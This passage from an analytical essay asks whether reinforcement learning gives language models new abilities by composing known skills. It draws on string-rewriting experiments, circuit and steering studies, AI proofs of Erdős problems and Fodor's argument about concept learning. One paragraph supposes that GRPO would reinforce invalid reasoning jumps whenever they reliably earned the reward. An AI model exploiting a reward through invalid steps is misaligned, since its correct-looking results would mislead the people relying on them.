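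RFT discards the two wrong answers. The macro and the jump each appear once in the remaining answers, and the model learns to imitate both. Like the teacher's footsteps in Anderson's example, the jump is an accidental part of a successful attempt. In Anderson's theory, people exclude such accidents by merging only steps that share a goal, while GRPO excludes them by comparing successes with failures.

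This comparison of GRPO and RFT is better controlled than the one by Yuan and colleagues, because both methods used the same problems, group size and optimizer, and kept drawing fresh samples. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two would change the model in the same direction. The gap between them comes from repeatedly training on small groups.

However, GRPO does not check whether each step is valid. If an invalid jump reliably led to the right letter, it would appear more often in correct answers, and GRPO would reinforce it. Abdulsalam and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the prompt included the target letter. If it did, such jumps would have been an easy way to earn rewards, which makes it notable that they stayed rare.

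### The chains a model saw in pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. When three expansions and one contraction are possible, the contraction has a 25 percent chance of being chosen if all four options have equal weight. Giving contractions a weight of 4, as in the main experiment, raises that chance to 4/7, or 57 percent. A higher weight makes contractions more common overall and makes several in a row more likely.

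The model never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions during RL when the weight was low, but with higher weights it developed them earlier and used them more. To test whether this was due to the number of contractions or to how many occurred in succession, the researchers built another dataset with about as many contractions as the weight-2 data but fewer in succession. The model trained on it behaved much like the one trained with a weight of 1.

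So two models can be trained on the same rules and a similar number of contraction examples, yet differ in whether they learn to merge steps during RL. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that having the parts is enough. RL's contribution was also limited, because the successful models had already practised short runs of contractions in pretraining. This consecutive practice may have made merging easier to learn, or it may only have made the models more likely to solve problems at the start of RL and earn rewards.

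### Merging steps in Boolean circuits

A macro in this artificial language is a fixed string of letters, so the model might just have memorized the rewarded strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, had to simplify logic circuits.

The circuits combine true-or-false inputs through gates. An XOR gate, written ⊕, gives true only if its two inputs differ, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) always equals A. Simplifying this expression one gate at a time takes two steps, and a macro does it in one. The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens, used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate did and how to remove a single gate, and then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens.

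Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of the 40 test problems that fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing difficulty levels, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

The next table shows how often the trained model correctly applied each kind of macro on test circuits where the macro could have been useful. X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The supervised examples included none of the four macros.

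| Macro | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorized strings. It also applied what it had learned to the third macro, which, like the first two, removes a part of the circuit whose value is constant. It never used the fourth, which works on a different principle.

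The fourth macro is the absorption law, a standard textbook identity, and Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included a good deal of Boolean algebra. If GRPO had only brought back identities learned in pretraining, one might expect this one to appear as well. More likely, the model learned to merge steps of the particular kind that GRPO rewarded, with a little room for variation.

In these experiments, the model learned which steps to merge without being told. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) supplies the boundaries when training language-model agents, which carry out tasks through long series of actions. A model divides successful attempts into phases and writes a small program for each phase. Training then turns these programs back into blocks of actions, and the finished agent produces whole blocks without using the programs. The paper supplies the boundaries because a reward given only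 at the end of a task provides little information about where a block should start and stop. Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned workable boundaries from such a reward, but on much simpler tasks and under a length limit that favoured shorter solutions.

### Where the comparison with people fails

The small transformer replaced sequences of familiar steps with single steps and then reused them, as Anderson's theory of composition says people do. But in his theory, learners merge rules that already work, so the merged rule normally has the same effect as the originals. The transformer has no comparable safeguard, so it produced both valid and invalid jumps and needed many failed attempts to separate them.

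A model can also compose steps without compiling them, as Yuan and colleagues' model did when it wrote out its intermediate results. That model learned to complete the sequence, whereas Anderson's composition can begin only after someone has completed it at least once. His theory can therefore support the claim that a well-practised combination becomes a unit in its own right, but it doesn't explain how a learner first manages a combination, which Yuan and colleagues' experiment studied.

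Most of the human evidence is also about speed and memory load. Before compilation, the student could already apply the congruence rule with effort, and people could already press the right buttons for any pattern of lights. DreamCoder's named combinations are a better example of shortcuts that extend what a learner can find, because they made a very long search short enough to finish.

When there is a limit on time or length, though, a faster method can solve problems that a slower one can't. Abdulsalam and colleagues limited their base model to 256 tokens, too few for a full solution by single contractions at the hardest levels. They did not report testing it with a higher limit. If it could have solved those problems with more tokens, RL would have taught it a shorter method for something it could already do. The level 1 results suggest that more tokens alone would not have been enough,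 because solutions at that level did fit, and the base model still failed on 6 of the 16 problems in 1,024 attempts.

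## Whether composing needs new internal mechanisms or only reroutes old ones

When a model learns to solve duplicate(compress(x)) after failing at it, training may have connected the parts of the network that already carried out compress and duplicate, or it may have built a new part.

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position. A *circuit* is a set of these components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by switching components off, often by replacing their output with an average value, and checking whether the behaviour remains.

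The two hypotheses make different predictions.

| Test | If training reroutes old parts | If training builds a new mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Compare circuits before and after | The circuits for single skills survive, and the composite uses them | The composite also needs components that did nothing comparable before |
| Make a small edit to the earlier model | The edit reproduces most of the gain | The edit reproduces little of it |
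| Count the weights that changed | Few | Probably many |

### Where the model keeps the intermediate result

The predictions also depend on whether the model can write down its steps. For example, to answer "In what year was the director of *Cape Fear* born?", a model can first identify the director, Martin Scorsese, and then recall that he was born in 1942.

A language model produces each token with one *forward pass*, a single run from the first layer to the last. If it first writes "The director is Martin Scorsese", the next forward pass processes the name like any other input text. The layers that would answer "When was Martin Scorsese born?" can then supply the year. The model only has to write the name, keep generating, and attend to the name as it does so.

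If the model has to answer immediately, it must do both steps in one pass. Its early layers have to get from the film to its director, Scorsese, and its later layers have to get from Scorsese to his birth year, 1942. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a pass, so if the model can look up Scorsese's birth year only in its early layers, it identifies him too late to use them. It could store both facts and still need a new mechanism to combine them.

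Most of the experiments on RL and composition let the model write out its steps, so composing skills in these experiments may only require rerouting existing mechanisms. However, a model that learns macros does some of that work in a single forward pass.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested single-pass composition on 18 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. When Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 could do both steps separately, it still failed to combine them 20 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 percent for the 405-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, failed 18 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, which did not reason first. Those two models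 probably differ in other ways too, and all the models tested are now old.

They then used the *logit lens*, which translates a middle layer's activity into words as if it were the final layer. When the smaller Llama had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" typically showed up in the middle layers before "auténtico" did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't show up at all, even when the year was correct. The logit lens can miss information stored in another form, but a second decoding method and direct changes to the model's activity gave similar results.

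So a model can answer a two-step question correctly without performing both steps, because it may have learned a direct association between films and years. In that case, neither hypothesis about combining circuits applies.

### Learning to take both steps in one pass

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, followed a small transformer while it learned to combine facts. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 single facts, which linked each of 2,000 invented entities to others by 20 relations. They also included some of the two-step facts that followed from 95 percent of those single facts.

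The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, when it could answer at most 9.2 percent of new two-step questions. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. But even after 2 million training steps, the model had not learned to combine the other 5 percent of facts, which it had seen only on their own.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a question, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a run on a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the lower layers found the linking entity (Scorsese, in the film example), and the upper layers used it to find the answer. The linking entity was already detectable before the jump, but it had little effect on the answer. The second step formed gradually during the long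 training.

They think the model first memorized the two-step facts and later replaced this with a method that stores fewer facts. In one run, the training data contained about 274,000 two-step facts. Memorizing everything would mean storing about 314,000 facts, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Training penalizes large weights, which favours the two-step circuit in the long run.

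The same circuit explains the failure on the remaining facts. The upper layers hold a second copy of a fact only if training used that fact as a second step. The other facts are stored only in the lower layers, where the second step can't access them.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this history. It reports that models already follow the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before they grok, and that a model can grok without forming the circuit. But its models reuse the same weights in several layers, so they may learn differently from Wang and colleagues' model.

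This is the clearest case of composition needing new mechanisms, but it only covers answers produced in a single pass. When Kong and colleagues left functions out of RL, their model also became worse at using them in composites. That model could write out its steps, so missing copies in the upper layers are a less likely explanation. Kong and colleagues inferred the routing mechanisms they describe from accuracy, so these mechanisms may not match any identifiable set of components.

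### Whether old circuits survive fine-tuning

Early studies of fine-tuning mostly supported the rerouting view. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities and usually added a "wrapper", a small change that makes the model appear to have gained or lost an ability. When they trained the model on a task where a hidden ability was useful, the ability returned within a few updates.

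The suppression objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment depends on there being a wrapper of this kind. A very fast recovery during RL would support that explanation but wouldn't prove it.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes the circuit that Meta's Llama-7B used to track which object was in which box. The researchers then tested the same attention heads, without adjusting the circuit, in three fine-tuned versions of the model and found that the circuit had persisted in all three. But Llama-7B could already do the task to some extent, so the study shows how fine-tuning improves an existing ability, not how a model starts to combine two skills.

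*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports the opposite, that new specialized attention heads emerge when models learn complex reasoning. Training models to imitate worked solutions gradually added stable heads. GRPO activated relatively few heads and dropped many of them, and their survival closely tracked changes in the reward. Every head was in the network before this training, so a "new" head is one that has taken on a new role. Without knowing what the head did before, it is hard to say whether training built a new mechanism or rerouted an old one.

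### Reproducing the gain by steering

If the earlier model already has the necessary mechanisms, activating them at the right moments should produce much of the later model's performance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *steering vectors*, lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity to encourage a behaviour.

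They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they learned a vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step. They then ran both models on each problem. Wherever the models predicted different next tokens, they read the category from the trained model and added the matching vector to the base model.

For four models trained only with RL, steering the base models recovered an average of 76 percent of the improvement from training on three mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, steering raised a 7-billion-parameter base model from 71.5 to 90.7 percent, close to the trained model's 93.4. The researchers steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model, the same method recovered 11 percent of the improvement.

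Control experiments on two of the RL models suggest that the recovery depended on using the right vectors, not just on disturbing the base model. Choosing the category at random cut the recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. But in their experiment the trained model decided when to use each one, and deciding what to do next is a large part of searched composition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that individual reasoning habits existed before RL, but it doesn't show how the model learned to order them. On the two harder benchmarks, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the improvement. The rest could include new mechanisms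 or reflect imperfect steering.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) notes that researchers widely see steering vectors as amplifying computations a model can already do. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a case that only partly fits this view. The researchers took a vector from a base model's activity and added it to a version of that model trained to reason, which then reliably backtracked (went back on an earlier step). Adding the same vector to the base model had no such effect. The base model already represented something related to backtracking, but only the trained model used that representation to backtrack.

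### How many weights change

RL seems to leave most of a model's weights alone. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after RL and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Two further experiments repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, which produced almost the same model.

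Part of this effect comes from how computers store numbers, so it supports rerouting less strongly than it appears to. Models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds each weight to two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that RL computes adjustments for nearly all the weights, but that most are too small to change the rounded values. A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical RL step might change it by 0.000003. It would take around 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

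*The Path Not Taken* (2025) also criticizes Mukherjee and colleagues for treating any two weights within 0.00001 of each other as equal, regardless of the weights' size. Using a measure that accounts for rounding, it found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with mostly 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The two methods do differ, but RL's smaller steps may explain much of the gap.

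Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes that do register in nearly every weight matrix, and together these changes affected almost every independent direction in which the matrices could act. They also found that separate RL runs changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes in two RL-trained models pointed in almost unrelated directions.

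The number of changed weights also doesn't show whether training taught a model to compose skills. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse changes after rejection fine-tuning, the method that largely failed to teach Yuan and colleagues' model to compose.

A better test is how small a change is enough. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used RL to train only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, and brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. 26 bytes seems too little to hold a new method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly all of what it needed. But base models of this kind already solve most GSM8K problems. It would be stronger evidence about composition if a similarly small change could teach a model to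 combine skills it had never combined.

### Circuits for parts and wholes

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) comes closest to tracing circuits through a controlled experiment on composition. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. One task is to prove "p and q" from p and q, and another is to prove "p or q" from p alone. A composite task is to prove "(p and q) or r" from p and q, which needs the rules from both tasks. The models write their answers without intermediate working.

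Sheng and Fu first trained models on the parts, on the composites, or on the parts followed by a mixture of both. They then applied GRPO to composites only. The table shows accuracy on composites and the share of each composite's circuit that was not in the circuits for its parts. They call these extra components *bridge nodes*.

| Training before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Bridge nodes after RL |
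|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, then both | 43.8% | 68.5% | 34.3% |
| Parts only | Not reported | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Composites only | 36.4% | 50.6% | 2.1% |

The models that gained most had the largest share of bridge nodes, as the new-mechanism hypothesis predicts. But the other two rows are hard to interpret. The models trained on parts could hardly do the composites, so it isn't clear what their composite circuits represent. The models trained on composites learned to do those, but the reported averages imply that after RL they solved only about 4 percent of the separate single-rule tasks. In a second set of runs with more varied wording, the models trained on both gained even more from RL, 31 points, with only half the share of bridge nodes.

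Switching off the bridge nodes gives more direct evidence. In one RL-trained model, this lowered accuracy on the five composites from nearly 100 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, while accuracy on the parts stayed above 99 percent. The composites therefore depended on components that the parts didn't need.

But RL did not have to create those components. Models that had received only supervised training also had bridge nodes, and switching them off reduced accuracy on one composite from 99.5 percent to zero. In another test, Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the relevant parts and switched off all other components. The models still made about 92 percent of their correct predictions on composites, as expected if composing reroutes existing mechanisms. However, the circuits contained on average at least half of all the components that could have been selected, so some overlap with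 the components needed for composites would occur by chance. Keeping random sets of the same size preserved about 30 percent of correct predictions.

They mainly argue that such findings depend heavily on how researchers choose and compare circuits. When they compared the ten most important attention heads in each of two models, the overlap was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many heads had tied scores, and the program broke the ties by list order. When it broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03.

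The supervised and RL-trained models in the bridge-node tests had also learned from different data, so they aren't the same model before and after RL. Nobody appears to have traced one model's circuits from when it could do only the parts to when it could combine them. Yuan and colleagues' string functions would suit such a study. Researchers could find the components that pass the output of `compress` to `duplicate` in the RL-trained model, then check what those components did in the first-stage model.

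### From mechanism to novelty

Even a complete circuit diagram wouldn't settle whether composing counts as a new capability. Suppose a network has working circuits for all 25 string functions, but the connection that would carry one function's result to the next has a weight of zero. Changing that weight could let the model solve all 625 two-function problems, which it couldn't do before, even though training built no new circuit for any function.

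A model can also develop a new circuit for a task it could already do. The upper layers of Wang and colleagues' model stored second copies of facts that the lower layers already held. If a model could already answer the *Cape Fear* question by first writing down the director's name, learning to answer it in a single pass would require new mechanisms but produce the same answer.

The number of changed weights is no better a measure of novelty. Rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes nearly every weight in that layer but not what the network does.

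Knowing a model's circuit can help researchers predict where an ability will transfer. Wang and colleagues' model failed on facts that had no copy in the upper layers, and testing it on single facts would not have revealed the problem. A model that passes results along one shared route should be able to use that route with a newly learned function, whereas a model with a separate route for each pair of functions would need practice with every new pair.

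## Discoveries built from known moves in mathematics and games

Mathematicians often get credit for a discovery even when other people had already proved every lemma it relies on. According to the argument from human credit, a model deserves the same credit. If a person who finds a new arrangement of known steps has done something new, so has a model that learns to arrange them.

Mathematicians sometimes reason this way. In October 2026, OpenAI published a claimed result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the response of Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

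### Invention as choice

In *Science and Method* (1908), the mathematician Henri Poincaré described invention, including his own, as choosing the few useful combinations of mathematical facts. Anyone can make new combinations, he wrote, but their number is unlimited and most are worthless. He thought that a good mathematician hardly considers the useless ones, and that the most fruitful ones often join ideas from distant fields.

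Poincaré's best-known example concerns what he called Fuchsian functions. As he stepped onto a bus during a geological excursion, he realized that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He already knew both subjects well and discovered the connection between them.

This account supports giving credit for combinations, but only if the solver chooses which ones to pursue. A solver that tried combinations indiscriminately and relied on a checker to find the correct one might arrive at the same theorem without choosing in Poincaré's sense.

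The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), treats combination as one of three types of creativity:

- *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules. Once chemists knew that carbon atoms could form rings, they could look for other ring-shaped molecules.
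- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves. August Kekulé did this when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as open chains.

*OMEGA* adapted these types to sort its mathematics problems. The types are harder to apply to a finished discovery, because the answer depends on which rules one considers. For example, a chess player can overturn the accepted rules of good play while following the rules of the game.

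### AlphaZero

Chess is also the extreme case of building from known parts, since every game is a sequence of legal moves. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that their program AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It began by playing random moves against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used those suggestions to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict the actual winner and the moves the search had favored.

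After about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined about 60 million, so it didn't win by trying more combinations.

The rules gave AlphaZero all its primitives, the legal moves, before training, and it never had to learn how to execute one. It still gained a capability in the natural sense of the word. If playing only legal moves meant that it had gained none, a player who moves at random would have the same capabilities as AlphaZero.

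AlphaZero shows that choosing among known moves can be a learned ability, but it doesn't show that RL gives this ability to language models. When two equally weak players meet, one sometimes wins, so AlphaZero could learn from its earliest games. A language model that never solves a composite has no successes to learn from. Yue and colleagues also point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a game player has moves, and that it starts from habits learned in pre-training, whereas AlphaZero started with none.

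### The unit distance conjecture

Recent AI results in mathematics fit the argument from human credit more closely, because people get credit for results like these. In May 2026, OpenAI announced the most closely examined one, a disproof of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. In a square grid with a spacing of 1/5, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, including the one that is 3/5 across and 4/5 up. With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős got a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The AI proof shows that there is a fixed ε above zero such that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

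Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain where the pieces came from in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The grid corresponds to the complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. There, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives 3/5 + 4i/5, which has size exactly 1 and is the same step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up. The AI proof uses larger number systems, in which a single prime can split into many such pairs, so the number of possible ratios grows exponentially with the size of the system.

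Those larger systems come from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, which ensures that the systems' whole numbers don't become too thinly spread. The method for producing many numbers of size 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used for a different purpose. The proof arranges the numbers as a lattice in a high-dimensional space, cuts out a bounded region and projects it onto the plane. Other mathematicians had already used high-dimensional lattices from the same source to build codes and pack spheres.

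The nine mathematicians say the proof relies crucially on these earlier ideas, "at least in retrospect". They say the two main lemmas were new, as was the decision to let the number system keep growing while counting numbers of size 1. OpenAI had asked them to assess the proof, but they also wrote out a complete and simpler proof of their own, with ε about 6 × 10^(−38). Someone later formalized the result in the proof language Lean, which took 1.2 million lines of code according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

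Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* concludes that the model cleverly applied existing ideas from several fields but invented no new techniques. But The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the combination and used it as a technique to disprove another major conjecture.

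It is less clear how much choosing the model did. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, told Scientific American that AIs can try all known methods and "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. That sounds more like persistence than Poincaré's discernment. But the model's working also includes a reason for its choice of direction, which was that the best arrangements might be algebraic but enormously complicated, so number fields deserved a closer look.

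### Which results people have checked

Erdős left hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note that many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, therefore picked 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting, all open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help.

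A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems within the budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups.

One of the five, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. It states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. Astra's proof goes through all possible orderings of the graph's points and counts the cases where a later point shares an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! of these. An inductive argument shows that a graph lacking one of the trees can have at most (k − 2)n! of them, so

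2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more edges must contain the tree.

Undergraduates learn both induction and how to count one thing in two ways. For over 60 years, people had apparently missed a quantity to which both techniques could usefully apply. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", though he warns that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested any of the five.

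Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but judging whether its ideas are new requires knowing the literature. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes specialists' reactions to ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. One proved that a certain type of mathematical group exists. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, but Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Another result, on packing balls in high dimensions, depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing it.

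OpenAI's much larger release in October 2026 is weaker evidence for now. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved at least 372. Only 127 of those came with formal proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the release's 722 manuscripts. News accounts disagree about whether the company's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it did, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it had not endorsed them. Still, the release included solutions to many of Bloom's selected problems. By 29 October, 17 of the 68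 had been solved, counting solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI.

### A new product and a new ability

A combination of known steps can be a real discovery, and models have produced some. But a model doesn't necessarily gain a capability by producing one. People give credit for a discovery because the product is new to the world, which doesn't show that the solver can now do something it couldn't do before.

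Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in one of three attempts. All three used the same model, though the budget and set-up varied. The successful attempt produced a new proof without giving Astra any ability it had lacked during the other two. Likewise, a mathematician who applies a familiar method to a neglected problem may publish a new theorem without getting better at mathematics.

More often, a learner gains an ability that is new to the learner but already common elsewhere. A child who learns long division can then do something that millions of people already can. When one of Qu's small models learned to combine moving a digit with adding three, it succeeded at a task it had failed before, but a short computer program could do the same task.

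Boden makes a related distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. But an idea can be new to a person without requiring a new ability. A good chess player has such ideas in most games, using skills they acquired years ago.

The ball-packing dispute shows why the two questions need different evidence. Miller deserves credit for the argument because he published it first, however Astra arrived at it. But to judge Astra's ability from the proof, we need to know whether the argument was in its training text. If Astra worked it out independently, it did something as difficult as Miller did, even though it produced nothing new, whereas if it was trained on Miller's paper, it had less left to find.

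A single proof is much weaker evidence of ability when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person, because a company can set a model thousands of problems and announce only the successes. A defender of the argument from human credit could reply that people treat discoveries as evidence of ability, and that universities hire mathematicians on that basis. This is reasonable for people because they can seriously attempt only a limited number of problems in a career.

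Repeated attempts are more informative. Astra disproved one of Bloom's problems in six attempts out of six, and proved another in four out of four. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments in each set of attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain these results. But they come from one finished model, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare that model with a version from before a particular stage of training. Astra may solve these problems because RL taught it to combine techniques, because it knows more techniques, or because it could already combine them after pre-training.

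The analogy does show that a result can be nontrivial even if all its parts were already known. Golod and Shafarevich's theorem had been in print for about sixty years and Ellenberg and Venkatesh's method for nearly twenty when the unit distance conjecture was disproved. Specialists had access to both, but most of them believed Erdős's conjecture and were trying to prove it, so part of the difficulty was knowing whether to try to prove or disprove it. A model faces the same kind of difficulty whenever it has to find its own plan, even if it can already carry out every step.

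## If recombination is never new, whether anything learned is new

According to the closure argument, a model that has `compress`, `duplicate` and the rule for nesting them gains nothing when it learns to run one on the output of the other. A simpler and stronger principle is that no rearrangement of existing parts is ever new. But that principle applies to far more than string functions:

1. Every answer is a string of tokens, and the base model can already emit every such string, because it gives each one some probability.
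2. Recombining what is already available is not new.
3. Training changes only which strings the model emits and how often.
4. Therefore, no training gives a model a new capability.

The argument that recombination is never new doesn't depend on the training being RL, so it also rules out learning in pretraining and in humans. Anyone who can press the keys of a piano can already play every note of a Beethoven sonata, and years of lessons change only the order and timing. By the same reasoning, a toddler who can make all the sounds of English would already be able to give a lecture on thermodynamics.

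People clearly learn, so something in the argument must be wrong. The first premise is the easiest to give up, and Yue and colleagues never relied on it, since they count only solutions that turn up in a feasible number of attempts. But anyone who gives it up can no longer dismiss a combination just because its parts are old. If a model almost never produced the combination before training and often does afterwards, the combination is new by Yue and colleagues' measure.

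Another way to avoid concluding that nothing learned is new is to say that pretraining creates skills and later training only arranges them. Anyone who says this would have to explain why `compress` is a skill and `duplicate(compress(x))` is an arrangement, when both are made of smaller steps.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion about people in *The Language of Thought* (1975), 13 years before he and Pylyshyn wrote about systematicity. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces his argument through several versions. The argument starts from a kind of experiment psychologists use to study concepts, in which a volunteer looks at shapes of different colours and sizes and has to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red.

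Fodor thought the volunteer could learn this only by forming hypotheses and testing them. But to test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, the volunteer must already be able to think "small or red". The experiment can therefore change what the volunteer believes about daxes, but not what the volunteer is able to think. In 1975, Fodor concluded that learning can never increase the range of thoughts a mind can express.

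In 1981, he added that most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms. He argued that nobody could put such a concept together from parts, so it must be innate, and he applied this even to "carburetor", though he admitted that he wasn't convinced. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects his conclusion but agrees that sensory ideas alone can't express the meanings of words such as "cause", "good" and "seven".

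Fodor later decided that he didn't need the claim about definitions. His revised argument, transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), uses "bachelor" as an example. If a bachelor is an unmarried man, then learning the concept means confirming the hypothesis that "bachelor" expresses the property of being an unmarried man. Anyone who can consider that hypothesis can already think about unmarried men, and so already has the concept.

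Fodor's argument closely resembles the collapse argument. Rule and Piantadosi point out that his reasoning also applies to neural networks. A network's design determines all the values its weights could take, and training only selects among them, so whatever the network ends up computing was available from the start.

But Fodor was arguing about what people can think, while the debate about language models is about what the models can do. In the same talk, he criticized psychologists for treating a concept as a skill, such as the ability to sort dogs from other animals. He said people can think about things they can't sort. By his own account, having a concept is different from having a skill, so an argument that nobody can learn concepts doesn't show that nobody can learn skills. Rule and Piantadosi mention a similar objection from the philosopher Jerry Samet and colleagues, who observed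 that people learn to shoot a free throw without testing hypotheses.

Fodor also denied that his argument made every concept innate, since people might acquire concepts by some process other than learning, as a young bird imprints on its mother. Similarly, even if RL doesn't "teach" a model to compose but merely causes it to start composing, the model can still do something it couldn't do before.

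### Carey on how children learn to count

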